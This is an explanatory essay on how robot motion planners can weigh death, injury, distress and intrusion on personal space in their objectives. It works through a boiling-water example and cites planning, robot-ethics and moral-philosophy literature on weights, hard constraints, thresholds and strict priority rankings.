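# How robots can weigh physical harm: death, injury, distress and intrusion on personal space in one objective

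## What a robot's objective is and how harm can enter it

Robots that work among people can injure them, frighten them or get in their way, and nearly every useful movement carries some chance of one of these. Engineers keep that chance low partly through hardware, with padded bodies, weak motors and sensors that cut the power when somebody steps too close. Software has to do the rest. A robot with several ways of doing a job needs a rule for choosing among them, and whoever writes the rule must decide, in numbers, how long a delay to accept for a smaller chance of a burn and whether a fright counts at all compared with a broken wrist.

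Most robots now in use have a single purpose, like spray-painting car bodies, and seldom face such choices. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of these single-purpose robots at around 5 million. For humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people, they give about 2,500 shipments in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Their essay opens in an imaginary care home of 2036, where humanoids bring coffee to the residents and the software generates possible outcomes and picks the safest plan in a fraction of a second. They point out that a robot that does the right thing 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day would still get 100 of them wrong. One route past a resident may carry a slightly higher chance of a scald while another startles her, so somebody has to decide beforehand which is worse, and by how much, before the software can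 pick the safest plan.

### How a planner scores its options

The software that chooses movements, the planner, starts from the robot's present state: its position and speed, what it carries, where the people are. It generates candidate sequences of commands and uses a model of the robot's motion to predict where each sequence leads. A formula, the cost function, then gives every candidate a number, and the robot carries out the candidate with the smallest. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of control and machine-learning methods, write the number as a sum over time steps, with a final charge for the state in which the plan ends:

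> total cost = cost of step 0 + cost of step 1 + … + cost of step N − 1 + cost of the final state

A robot that fetches a cup might receive a small penalty for each second and each joule it uses, and a large one if the cup is not on the table at the end. In model predictive control, one of the methods in the review, the planner looks for the commands that minimize the total penalty over a short period ahead, sends only the first command to the motors, and then plans again from wherever the robot is.

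Wheels slip and people move, so the planner can predict only a range of outcomes for each candidate. The usual remedy is the expected cost: the cost of each outcome times its probability, summed over the outcomes. A spill that costs 50 and happens once in a thousand trips adds 0.05 to the cost of every trip. (A designer can also charge for the variance, so that of two plans with the same average the steadier one wins.)

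### Four ways to write harm in

The most direct way to include harm is to treat it as one more item in the sum. Each kind of harm gets a weight, the factor that multiplies it before the planner adds everything up, so it trades against everything else at a fixed rate. Suppose serious injury has a weight of 10,000 and each second of the robot's time adds a penalty of 0.01. A one-in-a-million chance of serious injury then adds the same penalty as one second. Whoever sets the weights sets that rate, even if they never work it out. Brunke and colleagues describe a variant, the soft constraint, in which the designer sets a limit that plans may exceed and adds a penalty that is zero only for plans that stay within it. In effect, this penalty is also a weighted item in the sum.

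A hard constraint works outside the sum, as a condition that a plan must meet before the planner considers it, however well it would score. Home robots already come with some. 1X's *Neo Cooking with Nick* is a set of notes to a video in which a remotely operated prototype of the company's humanoid, NEO, cooks a steak. According to the notes, the first owners will not get cooking as a feature, because 1X wants NEO to gain experience with safer tasks before it handles "sharp or hot objects". SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech news article on the robot, also reports a complete block on cooking at the start. Owners can mark off rooms too, according to the article, but if they mark off the bathroom, NEO never goes in to clean it. Constraints like these are easy to check because they need no estimate of how likely a burn is, but they rule out the harmless instances of a task as well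 as the dangerous ones.

A risk threshold is a probability of harm, or an amount of expected harm, above which the planner discards a plan or keeps it only as a last resort, so the planner has to estimate that probability or amount. Brunke and colleagues write this as a safety condition that must hold with probability at least p, which becomes a hard constraint when p = 1. Another version caps the expected total harm over a whole run. Their review puts that version in the weakest of its three levels of safety, alongside penalties, presumably because a robot can stay under a cap on average harm while occasionally doing terrible harm, if enough of its other runs are harmless.

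A limit on risk gives the robot no reason to reduce risk further once a plan is below the limit, unless the designer also puts a weight on the remaining risk. With a limit of one in 100,000, plans with risks of one in a million and one in a billion count as equally good. Brunke and colleagues note that designers do combine hard and soft limits in practice, typically with hard limits on motor commands and sometimes soft ones on the states the robot may enter.

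Strict priority, or lexicographic order, ranks the concerns. A lower-ranked concern matters only when plans tie on every higher-ranked one, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter. If harm ranks above speed, no gain in speed can justify any added harm, which a finite weight on harm can't guarantee. If every available plan does some harm, a hard constraint against harm rules them all out, while a strict ranking still selects the least harmful one.

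### Weld and Etzioni's first law

The best-known strict ranking in robotics is Isaac Asimov's three laws, from a 1942 short story. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn the first law into something a planning program could use. They had software agents in mind as much as physical robots. One of their examples is a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves the steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. Another is a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

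They asked how to define harm formally, how an agent can avoid it without an unmanageable amount of computation, what should happen when a goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when an agent should stop a person from harming herself.

Their definition of harm was deliberately minimal. The command dont-disturb takes a logical sentence, such as "each file is either still on the disk or has a copy on tape", and a plan satisfies the command if none of its actions makes the sentence false where it was true at the start. The agent need not repair what was already wrong. These commands can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

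When an action might violate such a sentence, the planner tries to avoid the violation. If it is told to free disk space, for example, it may consider deleting a paper that has no other copy. It must either copy the paper to tape first or find another way to free the space. If it can do neither, it refuses the order. Under a weaker command, restore, the agent should put things back by the end, such as by closing drawers and recompressing files, but only as far as the goal allows. The dont-disturb command therefore takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over restore.

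Weld and Etzioni considered using a utility function, which ranks the states of the world from better to worse, and conceded that it can express more than their commands. They rejected it because of the computation required. An agent with a utility function has to find the best plan, and in the worst case it must examine every plan to do so. Their own agent "satisfices", which means that it accepts any plan that meets the constraints and achieves the goal. Their objection concerns only computing time, so it leaves open whether harms are comparable. It also has less force for motion planning now, when the routine Brunke and colleagues describe is to repeatedly minimise an objective function over a short horizon.

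A more serious limit is that the scheme assumes the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has exactly predictable effects. The agent can then tell in advance whether a deletion will destroy a file, and it gives up little by putting safety strictly first, because many plans carry no danger. A resident who may stand up at any moment breaks all three assumptions. Weld and Etzioni named the static world and complete information as the most important assumptions to relax, and they also asked whether an agent could handle trade-offs without the computation that full decision theory requires.

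In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) added four types of explicit constraint to Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to various states with given probabilities and the planner maximises expected reward. The constraints forbid or require certain behaviour, and the planner cannot override them to gain more reward. Pynadath and Tambe proved their algorithm correct and reported results from a real deployment.

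### Death, injury, distress and closeness

A logical sentence is either true or false, so dont-disturb cannot express degrees of harm, which a robot near people needs. Death and injury, the two gravest harms, are events in the body that a doctor can confirm afterwards. Medicine already has a scale for injury, the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) first published in 1969 and last revised in 2015. AAAM's *AIS FAQ's* explain that the scale codes the type, location and severity of each injury, with severity running from 1 to 6. *Injury scoring*, from the NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation, an Australian health agency, names the six levels minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and maximal, and describes the last as "currently untreatable". For a person with several injuries, the highest single score is called the maximum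 AIS, or MAIS.

AAAM reserves level 6 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) for specific injuries and warns against using it to code a patient who has died, so a cost function needs a separate term for death. But an AIS score already reflects the threat to life. A designer who penalizes both a critical injury and the chance of dying from it therefore counts part of the same danger twice, unless the injury term covers only survivors. The levels are also only ranks. AAAM's statement *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)* describes the scale as consensus-derived and as a measure of relative severity. A 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the weights for the levels have to come from another source.

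Distress is the fear, alarm or mental strain that a robot causes a person, with discomfort as its mild form. Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017), in *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, separate it from bodily harm with a factory example. A robot uses a sharp cutting tool near people and is programmed to stop whenever someone comes too close. It never cuts anyone, but working beside it can still be stressful. A robot's appearance, gaze, speech or posture can also cause stress, and a person can suffer psychological harm through a remote interface, with no robot in the room. Lasota and colleagues note that stress can damage health, so distress and bodily harm are not fully separate.

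The mildest grade of harm, a space violation, occurs when the robot comes closer to a person than a set limit, however the person feels about it. A robot that passes 30 centimetres from a sleeping man violates his space without distressing anyone, while the same robot holding a knife at the far end of the kitchen may distress someone without violating their space. This definition appeals to engineers because a sensor can measure distance directly, unlike fear.

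### Boiling water in a living room

Suppose a home robot has to carry a pan of boiling water past a resident in an armchair. Plan A takes the direct route, close to her chair. Plan B takes a wide path around her. Plan C is to wait ten minutes until she leaves. The water will no longer be boiling by then, but the cost function doesn't include that loss. All the figures below are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the chance of a harm, or the time, followed by an arrow and the amount it adds to the plan's cost.

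| | Weight | Plan A: direct | Plan B: wide | Plan C: wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1,000,000 | 2 in a billion → 0.002 | 1 in a billion → 0.001 | 0 |
| Serious injury | 10,000 | 10 in a million → 0.1 | 4 in a million → 0.04 | 0 |
| Distress | 1 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0 |
| Space violation | 0.2 | certain → 0.2 | none → 0 | 0 |
| Time | 0.01 per second | 20 s → 0.2 | 35 s → 0.35 | 600 s → 6.0 |
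| **Total** | | **0.702** | **0.441** | **6.0** |

Plan B has the lowest total, so the robot takes the detour. The detour adds 15 seconds, which raises the total by 0.15, but it lowers the harm terms by 0.411. Most of that reduction comes from the milder harms, distress and the space violation. Without them, the direct route would have the lower total, at 0.302 against 0.391.

The risk of death adds only 0.002 to plan A's total of 0.702, less than a third of one per cent. Death has a hundred times the weight of serious injury and a million times the weight of distress, but that weight is multiplied by a chance of two in a billion. Plan B halves the chance of killing the resident, which lowers the total by only 0.001, as much as saving a tenth of a second would.

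The other three forms treat the same plans differently. A hard constraint against space violations rules out plan A before any totals are calculated, as does a risk threshold of five in a million for serious injury. In both cases, plan B then has the lower total. If avoiding distress has strict priority over saving time, the robot chooses plan C and waits the full ten minutes to spare the resident a one-in-twenty chance of alarm. It also waits if the designer bars every plan with any chance of causing death, since only plan C has none.

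## A bar on causing death when every movement carries some risk

In the boiling-water example, two kinds of rule lead the robot to choose plan C and wait: a hard constraint against any chance of causing death, and a strict ranking with death at the top. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, define such a ranking for planners that work with continuous movements. They number each plan's costs c₁, c₂ and so on in order of importance, and the ranking is then:

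> plan P beats plan Q if cᵢ(P) < cᵢ(Q) for some i, and cⱼ(P) = cⱼ(Q) for every j < i

For the home robot, c₁ would be the probability of death, c₂ the probability of serious injury, c₃ the expected distress, c₄ the space violation and c₅ the time.

Plan C has a zero chance of death only because the table is invented. A robot that stands in a living room for ten minutes with a pan of boiling water may have a motor fault, or somebody may walk into it. If the true chance of death is one in ten billion, the hard constraint rules out plan C as well, and the robot has no permitted plan. The strict ranking still selects plan C. If the robot can't wait because the resident needs the water now, the ranking selects plan B, because one in a billion is less than two in a billion. The chances of a scald or a fright don't affect that choice.

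### Almost no two plans tie

Plan B also has the lower weighted total, so the ranking doesn't lead to a worse choice here. But suppose there is also a plan D, in which the robot squeezes behind the armchair. Its chance of killing the resident is 0.99 in a billion, slightly below plan B's, but its chance of seriously injuring her is 40 in a million, ten times plan B's. The ranking now selects plan D. Over 100 billion such trips, plan D would save one life compared with plan B and cause 3.6 million more serious injuries. Hardly anyone who says that death is worse than injury means to endorse that trade.

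The problem is the word "equal" in the definition. Razzaq and colleagues point out that when a planner samples its movements from a continuous range, two plans are almost never exactly equal on the top concern, so that concern decides nearly every comparison and the lower ones stop mattering. The problem is worse with probabilities of death, because nobody can estimate them to within one per cent of one in a billion. The difference between plans B and D would be noise in the robot's model, and the robot would accept the extra scalds because of it.

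A large enough weight on death gives the same ranking in a more manageable form when costs are whole numbers with a known maximum. If three concerns each have a cost from 0 to 9, the top one can be multiplied by 100, the middle one by 10 and the last by 1. The digits of the total are then the three costs in order of priority, so a lower concern affects the ranking only when the concerns above it are tied. Razzaq and colleagues generalize this to N costs that never exceed M, numbered from most to least important, by multiplying cost i by (M + 1) to the power N − i.

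For continuous costs, they prove that no formula can represent a strict ranking as a single number. By a standard argument, if some score u represented the ranking for two costs, then for every value x of the first cost, the plans (x, 0) and (x, 1) would get different scores, with a gap between them. The gaps for different values of x could not overlap, because the first cost always takes precedence. Each gap would contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

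So for any finite weight on death, there is a pair of plans that the weighted sum and the strict ranking order differently. On death and injury alone, the sum would rank plan D above plan B only if death weighed more than 3.6 million times as much as serious injury. In the boiling-water table it weighs 100 times as much, so the sum ranks plan B higher, which is the result a designer who finds plan D absurd should want.

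### Zero risk, certainty or a threshold

Absolutist moral theories, which forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, face the same difficulty. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. A theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent, but not killing an attacker, needs to specify how sure the shooter must be that the skier is an attacker.

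Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory that gives one kind of reason strict priority over another, and considers three answers. The first, zero risk tolerance, rules out an act if it has any chance of a forbidden result. The second, maximal risk tolerance, rules out an act only if the forbidden result is certain. The third sets a threshold between these two.

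He rejects zero tolerance because almost every act has some chance of being of almost any kind. If breaking a promise is absolutely wrong and no risk of it is allowed, then everything a person does is wrong, because any act might break a promise she made years ago and has forgotten. A robot under the same rule could not carry the water or, as plan C's false zero shows, even stand still holding it.

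Maximal tolerance has the opposite defect. It forbids only actions that are certain to kill somebody, and almost no action is, so the prohibition almost never applies. A home robot following this rule could take every route in the table and nearly any other route.

Huemer argues that with a threshold, two permitted acts can add up to a forbidden one. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-100-million chance of death, and the robot has two errands, each with a chance of 0.8 in 100 million. Each errand is permissible whether or not the robot does the other. Together they carry a chance of about 1.6 in 100 million, which is over the threshold. Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", according to which, if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, it is right to do both.

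An infinite weight on death cannot rank plans that all carry some risk of death, because infinity times any positive probability is still infinity. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor who has three medicines for a disease that is fatal if untreated. All three cure it, but they trigger a fatal reaction with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. She should obviously give the last one, but all three have the same infinitely bad expected value, so the calculation gives her no reason to prefer any of them. A robot with an infinite weight on death would likewise score plans A and B equally. The strict ranking handles the doctor's case correctly because it compares the probabilities of death directly, but it still makes the robot choose plan D.

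Absolutists can also narrow the prohibition to intended harm. Huemer considers a reply based on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is always wrong to harm an innocent person intentionally but sometimes acceptable to do so as a foreseen side effect. A pilot may not know whether his bombs will kill civilians, but he can know that he isn't trying to kill any, so a zero-tolerance rule against intended killing leaves him free to act. Smith and Jackson doubt that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. Huemer's more serious objection is that someone who intends harm may still be uncertain whether the victim is innocent. If harming the guilty is sometimes permissible, absolutists must still say how likely a person's guilt has to be before harming that person is permissible.

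A planner's intentions may be easier to inspect than a pilot's, because an engineer can check whether a plan uses a person's death as a means to its goal. No plan for carrying water does this, so a ban on intended killing would allow every route in the table, including the one close to the armchair. Nearly all the deaths that a home robot might cause would be side effects, and the rest of the cost function would have to account for them.

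### The case for keeping a bar

Anyone who gives up the bar has to accept some rate of exchange between lives and everything else. With the weights in the boiling-water table, a one-in-100-million chance of death adds 0.01 to the total, the same as one second of the robot's time. A million robots that each make ten trips a day make 3.65 billion trips a year. If a software update saves one second on each trip but adds a one-in-100-million chance of death, it will kill about 36 people a year, yet the total will stay exactly the same. An absolutist will reply that no number of saved seconds justifies those deaths. Giving death a bigger weight doesn't answer this objection, because it only raises the number of saved seconds needed to offset a death.

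Many people share this intuition. The usual example in the literature is that one should give any number of people a mild headache rather than kill one innocent person, and Martin Smith notes that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called the principle "obviously true". A bar also has a practical advantage, particularly when companies build the robots. An engineer under pressure to raise throughput can halve a weight in the objective without anyone outside the company noticing, but outsiders can check whether a robot ever takes a plan from a forbidden class.

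The most promising way to defend strict priority is to hold that some probabilities are small enough to ignore. Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Smith builds on two ideas that he credits to Lee-Stronach. The first is that utilities can have several separate dimensions, so that death and headaches are never added together. The second is that some risks are de minimis, meaning so small that a decision-maker may ignore them. If the de minimis level is two in a billion, inclusive, plans A, B and D all count as free of any risk of death. The robot then compares them on injury and chooses plan B.

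Smith warns that ignoring de minimis risks, those below some probability limit, may destabilise the whole framework. One difficulty is that the size of a risk depends on how finely somebody describes the outcome. "The resident dies of a scald this year" can be split into 365 outcomes, one for each day, and each of these into 24, one for each hour. If the planner may ignore every outcome below the limit, a fine enough description lets it ignore all of them. Smith proposes measuring risk, for this purpose, by how abnormal the outcome would be. Two independent brakes and a backup battery failing in the same second would be abnormal, because it would need an explanation. People do stand up suddenly, so on this account a designer could not dismiss the risk of a resident standing up and knocking the pan just because it is rare.

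That matches how many engineers think about foreseeable accidents. It also creates a problem for a large fleet, in which freak failures happen every week. A manufacturer who ignored such failures because each was abnormal would be ignoring a predictable number of deaths, which matter as much as any others.

Smith mentions another approach, from Lazar and Lee-Stronach in 2019, which keeps everything in one sum but lets the lesser harms count for less and less as they accumulate. The first headache might have a value of −1, two headaches −1½ and three −1¾, so that the total never reaches −2, the value of a death. Smith's complaint is that this values one person's wellbeing less than another's, because the third person's headache counts for only a quarter as much as the first person's. (Whether many small harms add up to a large one at all is a dispute of its own.)

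A cap on the lesser harms, combined with a weight on death, gives a robot a threshold for the risk of death even if nobody programs one. Suppose the penalty for distress in any one plan can't exceed 1, and death has a weight of one million. Then a chance of death above one in a million outweighs any amount of distress, but a smaller chance may not. With Smith's illustrative values the threshold would be far too lax, because a certain headache for one person would outweigh a 49% chance of somebody's death.

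### What a threshold permits across a fleet

Suppose the designers set an explicit threshold that allows any trip with a chance of causing death below one in 100 million. One robot that made ten trips a day, all just under the limit, would cause a death about once in 27,000 years, so its owner could reasonably say that it never kills anyone. A million such robots would cause about 36 deaths a year. That is the most the threshold permits, and most trips would presumably carry much less risk. Plans A and B both pass, but if every trip in the fleet carried plan A's risk, the fleet would cause about seven deaths a year. With plan B's risk, it would cause between three and four.

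The figure also depends on what counts as one act. Rachman and colleagues imagined a care robot that makes 10,000 movements a day. If the designers apply the same limit to each movement rather than to each trip, the permitted number of deaths rises from about 36 a year to about 36,500. The software could also make a dangerous trip permissible by dividing it into enough short movements.

Huemer's courtroom example has the same structure. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. No court can be certain of guilt, so any court that punishes people must do so without certainty. Over thousands of trials it will almost certainly punish some innocent people, and whoever sets up the system knows this in advance. Huemer argues that if knowingly punishing the innocent is absolutely wrong, setting up such a system seems wrong too. A manufacturer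 that releases a million robots is in the same position as whoever sets up the courts. No robot takes a route that it predicts will kill anyone, but the manufacturer can be nearly certain that some of its customers will be killed.

One can defend thresholds by asking what each individual could object to. If the prohibition exists to protect individuals, and two errands put two different people at risk, neither person faces more than the permitted risk, and neither has a stronger complaint because of the other errand. Huemer's paradox then disappears for those two errands. It returns when the robot passes the same resident's armchair ten times a day. If each pass carried the maximum permitted risk, that resident would face about a 1 in 27,000 chance of death each year.

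This suggests setting the limit per person per year and having the robot track how much risk it has already exposed her to. Some planners for self-driving cars use a maximum acceptable risk. But a robot that was careless in March may use up her limit and stop bringing her drinks in December. The limit also allows many deaths across the fleet, since a risk of 1 in 27,000 for each of a million residents still means about 36 deaths. A regulator who cares about the total will not accept those deaths just because no individual has a strong complaint.

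The designers could instead limit the total number of expected deaths and divide that limit among the trips. If they accept one expected death a year across 3.65 billion trips, each trip may carry a risk of about 0.27 in a billion. Plans A and B both exceed that, so the robot waits. If the company then sells another million robots, the limit for each trip has to halve, and a route that was allowed last year becomes forbidden although nothing in the living room has changed. A finite weight on death avoids this problem because the penalty for a given risk stays the same however many robots there are. It also gives the robot a reason to prefer plan B. So a threshold works better as an outer limit added to a weight than as a replacement for one.

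### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

So far the rule has concerned deaths that the robot causes. The other half of Asimov's first law forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction. A robot can obey all of Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb commands at once by doing nothing, but duties to prevent death can conflict, since two people in different rooms may need help at the same moment.

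Suppose a care-home resident collapses and the robot can fetch a defibrillator from the corridor. Hurrying adds a one-in-a-million chance that it will knock over another resident and kill him. Getting the device to the patient a minute earlier improves her chance of survival by five percentage points. If the designers have limited the robot's chance of causing a death to one in 100 million, it has to stay where it is or move too slowly to help. If they have told it to minimise expected deaths from all causes, it hurries, because the expected benefit is 50,000 times the expected harm.

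The second instruction seems better except when the robot would have to kill one person to save more. Suppose a man is standing in a doorway, and the robot can reach two patients in time only by ramming him at a speed that will probably kill him. A robot that counts all deaths alike would ram him, because one death is fewer than two. A bar on causing death exists largely to exclude that kind of trade. A designer might therefore forbid any plan whose chance of killing someone exceeds a limit, perhaps one in a thousand, and below that limit let the robot weigh the risks it creates against the risks it removes. The robot could then run for the defibrillator, but it could not ram the man.

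If preventing death has strict priority over everything else, the robot also stops doing its job. There is always some small chance that a resident is choking in another room, so the robot would always have to go and check, and would never make coffee. Huemer describes the same effect with a donor who believes that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. Almost anyone given enough training and money has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor would have to give all charitable money to art.

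A threshold creates the reverse of the earlier paradox. Suppose the donor now has $20,000 and can fund two artists who each need $10,000. Each artist's chance of success is just below the threshold, so each gift on its own is a mistake and the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above the threshold, so the donor must give to both. The same problem can arise for a robot that interrupts its chores only for precautions that cut the chance of death by more than a set amount. Moving a trailing cable and closing a stair gate might each fall short of that amount but exceed it together.

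Even causing harm and allowing it are hard to distinguish when a machine is already moving. If the robot stops halfway across the room with the pan and someone trips over the robot, stopping helped cause the scald. Unlike a program that deletes files, a robot holding boiling water can't treat doing nothing as a safe default, because doing nothing is another plan with its own risks.

### A vacuum cleaner with weights of 1, 200 and 40,000

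Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use a single rule to forbid both causing injury and allowing it. Their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot shares two rooms with a person who wanders between them and makes messes. It has four norms: keep the rooms clean, avoid damage to itself, avoid injuring people or allowing them to be injured, and avoid talking to people while they are speaking. Kasenberg and Scheutz write each norm as a formula in temporal logic, which can express conditions like "always" and "until".

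They first considered having the robot maximise the probability of obeying every norm forever. Because the person keeps making messes, that probability may be zero for every course of action, which leaves the robot no basis for choosing. A hard constraint has the same problem when no plan satisfies it. So they let the robot suspend a norm at any time step in exchange for a penalty. The penalties are 1 for cleanliness, 5 for interrupting, 200 for damage to the robot and 40,000 for injury to a person. The robot minimises the expected total penalty, with each time step counting 0.99 times as much as the one before.

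In an easy case, room 1 has a puddle that would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming at once is 200, so the robot waits and cleans the other room if necessary.

Broken glass is harder, because it doesn't go away and injures the person each time she walks in. She changes rooms with a probability of 0.125 per step. Leaving the glass for a single step therefore carries an expected penalty of at least 5,001, which is 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 × 0.125 for the injury. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but the penalty for that is only 200, so the robot vacuums.

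The robot clears away the glass only because the norm also forbids allowing injury. The robot didn't drop the glass, so a norm that only forbade injuring people would add no penalty for leaving it there. The penalty for a permanently dirty floor is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100, which is less than the 200 for clearing the glass. The robot would therefore protect itself and leave the glass for the person to step on.

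These weights imitate strict priority as long as outcomes are certain and immediate. Suspending the other three norms at every step forever carries a total penalty of 100 + 20,000 + 500 = 20,600, which is less than the penalty for one certain injury now, so no combination of those norms can outweigh the injury. The imitation fails once the injury becomes unlikely enough. If a hazard lasts for only one step and has a 0.4% chance of injuring the person, ignoring it carries a penalty of 1 + 160 = 161. The penalty for damage to the robot is 200, so the robot would accept the chance of injury rather than the damage. A strict ranking would never permit that, but it would also sacrifice the robot to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of a cut finger.

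Delay also weakens the imitation. An injury certain to happen 530 steps from now counts for slightly less than 200, so the robot would let it happen to avoid damage today. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable, but they do so to keep the total penalty finite over an endless run.

The discount rate decides the outcome of one of the paper's scenarios. There is glass on the floor again, but the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Interrupting her has an expected penalty of 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever has a penalty of 100. The total of 103.96 is lower than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming, so the robot warns her and leaves the glass. With a discount factor of 0.995, leaving the glass would have a penalty of 200 even before adding the warning, so the robot would clean up. A reader therefore couldn't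 predict the robot's choice from the four weights alone.

All of this was done in a small simulation where the robot knew every probability exactly. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that future work could use strict ranking instead of weights, and researchers in automated driving have since developed that idea much further.

### Ranked rules for automated cars

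A car sometimes has to break a traffic rule, for example by crossing the centre line to pass a vehicle that has broken down. In 2019, Censi and others proposed handling such situations with rulebooks, which rank rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes rulebooks as easier to interpret than machine-learning models. But several plans can come out best, with no way to choose between them. The paper's planner therefore puts all the rules in a single strict order.

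They deal with the near-tie problem by rounding. In their example, two plans have costs of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). Strict priority selects the first plan because its first cost is 0.001 lower, whatever the second cost measures. So they divide the range of each rule's violations into intervals and give the planner only the interval number. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h then counts the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse.

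Rounding also turns the costs into whole numbers with a known maximum, so that weights can reproduce the ranking exactly. In the broken-down-vehicle example, collision comes first and is 0 or 1, lack of progress runs from 0 to 6, and leaving the lane runs from 0 to 3. Halder and colleagues multiply these by 32, 4 and 1:

| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
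| Pass the vehicle, return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass it, fail to return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass it with the most progress, fail to return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keep to the lane, make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The two lower rules add up to at most 27, so they never outweigh a collision at 32. For the full planner, with 12 rules, the same method gives a collision a multiplier of 2 to the power of 50, or about a million billion, far larger than Kasenberg and Scheutz's 40,000.

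Even a multiplier of that size works only when outcomes are certain. Violating the rule just below collision, which requires the car to make way for an ambulance, can carry a penalty up to 97% as large as the one for a collision. If the planner multiplied these penalties by probabilities, it would accept a 90% chance of a crash to avoid the worst violation of the ambulance rule. For a one-in-100-million chance of a collision to outweigh everything below it, the multiplier would have to be about 100 million times larger still. Halder and colleagues don't face this problem because their planner assumes that everything else on the road keeps its present velocity, then checks whether the planned path hits anything. Their experiments score collision only as yes or no, so scraping a parked van counts the same as running over a child.

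If a robot did rank plans by risk of death, its designer would need to place the intervals carefully. With a boundary at one in a billion, plans B and D both fall in the lowest interval, and the robot chooses plan B because it does better on injury. If the estimate for plan B rises to 1.001 in a billion, plan B moves into the next interval and the robot chooses plan D again. Halder and colleagues show, in 10,000 randomly generated problems with eight rules, that more intervals bring the result closer to the exact strict ranking. That is useful for traffic rules if the designer wants the exact ranking. For risks of death, the exact ranking led to plan D, so each interval has to be as wide as the difference in the chance of death that the designer is prepared to disregard.

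Razzaq and colleagues use a tolerance in place of fixed intervals. Their planner finds the lowest value of the top cost, keeps every plan within a set distance of it, and picks the one with the lowest second cost. With a tolerance of one in a billion, plan D's 0.99 sets the cut-off at 1.99 in a billion. Plans B and D stay in, plan A drops out, and plan B wins. (Without plan D the cut-off would be exactly 2 in a billion and plan A would survive, so a plan that nobody wants can affect which others the robot considers.)

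They show that the result is close to the true optimum with two costs, but that the error has no limit with three or more. The tolerance on the first cost may let in a plan with an unusually low second cost. The planner then discards every plan whose second cost isn't close to that one, perhaps including the best plan, and the remaining plans may be terrible on the third cost. A robot that ranks death, injury, distress, closeness and time has five costs. Razzaq and colleagues offer a slower planner that approximates the whole range of reasonable trade-offs, so that someone can choose among them afterwards.

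They also built a planner for fixed limits, which would suit a risk threshold, and found that the usual method can fail even when a permissible route exists. To save memory, a standard planner keeps only the best path to each area. If it is minimising distance under a limit on some other quantity, the shortest path into a narrow passage may already have used up nearly all of the allowance. Because the planner has discarded the longer paths, it can't get from the passage to the goal within the limit. Their version keeps several candidate paths for each area.

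Their tests of strict ranking used simulated vehicles among fixed obstacles, and ranked clearance from obstacles first and path length second. In one test, an upper corridor gave slightly more clearance and a lower one was shorter. A weighted planner that gave length 0.01 times the weight of clearance produced paths of widely varying length. At 0.05, it drifted towards the lower corridor. The ranked planner consistently took the upper corridor, with little variation.

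Halder and colleagues tested their single-score planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with the textbook method, which optimises one rule at a time and holds each result fixed for the next. The textbook method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios and took 4.9 seconds on average in the others, against 0.38 seconds for the single score. The simulated car is supposed to replan every 0.2 seconds, so even 0.38 seconds is too slow. In one scenario the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested the planner on a real road. In their design, a safety operator or an automatic check should approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, the car falls back on a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

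## A self-driving planner that shares out the risk of injury

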